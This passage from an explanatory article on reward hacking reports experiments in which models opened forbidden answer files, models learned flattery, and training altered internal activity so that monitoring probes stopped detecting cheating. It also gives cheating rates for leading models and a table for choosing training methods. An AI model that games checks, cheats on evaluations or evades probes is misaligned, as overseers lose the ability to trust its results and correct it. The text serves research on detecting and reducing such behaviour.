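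Fel and colleagues found that the penalty could suppress reward hacking without reducing honest performance. In their experiment, described by Booth in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, models solved mathematical puzzles and had access to a file of answers that they were told not to open. After ordinary training they opened it almost every time, but after training with the penalty they almost never did. When the researchers then gave the models chess problems, the model without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and the model with it did so less than 1% of the time. These models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

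The method can also penalise a model for relying on a concept, even if the model still recognises it. Fel and colleagues used this to reduce flattery in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the preference data. A similar penalty might also suit the AI loan officer in MONA's experiment, letting it read the applicant's nationality without basing the decision on it.

The main danger is that training makes the probe useless. An agent can lower its penalty by cheating less, or its internal activity can change so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. The second route is much more direct if the training algorithm can adjust the network specifically to lower the probe's score. When Fel and colleagues allowed this, hacking still fell, but the original probe became much less reliable, although a new probe trained on the changed network could usually detect the same concept.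 When they used the score only as a reward, the original probe remained largely reliable.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model gives further protection, because the model in training can't learn to evade the probe by changing its own activity. Goodfire did this in earlier work on false statements. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead runs the probe on the model as it trains, which it describes as closer to how large developers would use probes. But Fel and colleagues found that a frozen copy reduced harmful replies more than continually updated probes did, and kept the trained model easier to monitor.

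*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a probe doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. If an honest solution is nearly as easy to learn as a way to evade the probe, training will tend to find the honest solution. This argument is less reassuring when no honest attempt can pass. Probes may also be unnecessary for obvious cheats. In a small arithmetic experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that reinforcement learning mostly produced hacks that were visible in the output, and hidden ones almost never arose.

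### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models over 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported these figures from the two ends of the range:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
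| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the two companies' models took the first seven places in a ranking of how rarely models bypass evaluations. A developer can evidently reach a low rate on such a test without any announced use of one-step training, which weakens the case for accepting MONA's drawbacks on ordinary work.

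The figures don't show why the rates differ. Cleaner environments, penalties and safety training could all have contributed, and some models may have recognised the test. GPT-5.5 had submitted exploits in 26% of its attempts on SWE-Marathon, so OpenAI may have made progress, but the two tests are too different for a comparison to measure it. On another set of tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates of only 0% to 13.9% among 13 frontier models. A Google model had the highest rate in Gray Swan's results. Researchers at Google developed MONA, but the result is evidence about MONA only if Google used it to train that model.

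A rate of 0.8% may also be too high for some work. At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would cheat on about 80 of them. A company can accept this if each cheat means a poor report that someone will correct, but not if one of the 80 could disable a safety system.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether the final check measures everything the designer cares about, how well the overseer can judge a step before seeing its results, and how much harm an undetected hack could do. A check that ignores serious side effects counts as faulty here, even if it always identifies correct answers. The table is based more on the arguments and small experiments described so far than on direct comparisons between the methods.

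| Check on the final result | Overseer's judgement of single steps | Harm from an undetected hack | Method to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and out of the agent's reach | Good or poor | Low | Imitation, then outcome training |
| Sound and out of the agent's reach | Good or poor | High | The same, on copies of real systems and with few permissions |
| Faulty but repairable | Good or poor | Low | Outcome training with repaired checks, penalties for hacks and a monitor |
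| Faulty or missing | Good | Low | Approval of each step, with a longer horizon only where the reward is reliable |
| Faulty or missing | Good | High | One-step approval given before the results are known, with steps too small for serious harm |
| Faulty or missing | Poor | Low | Imitation of a trusted demonstrator, perhaps with quantilisation |
| Faulty or missing | Poor | High | No training on reward until the check or the overseer improves; imitation only if a person authorises every dangerous action |
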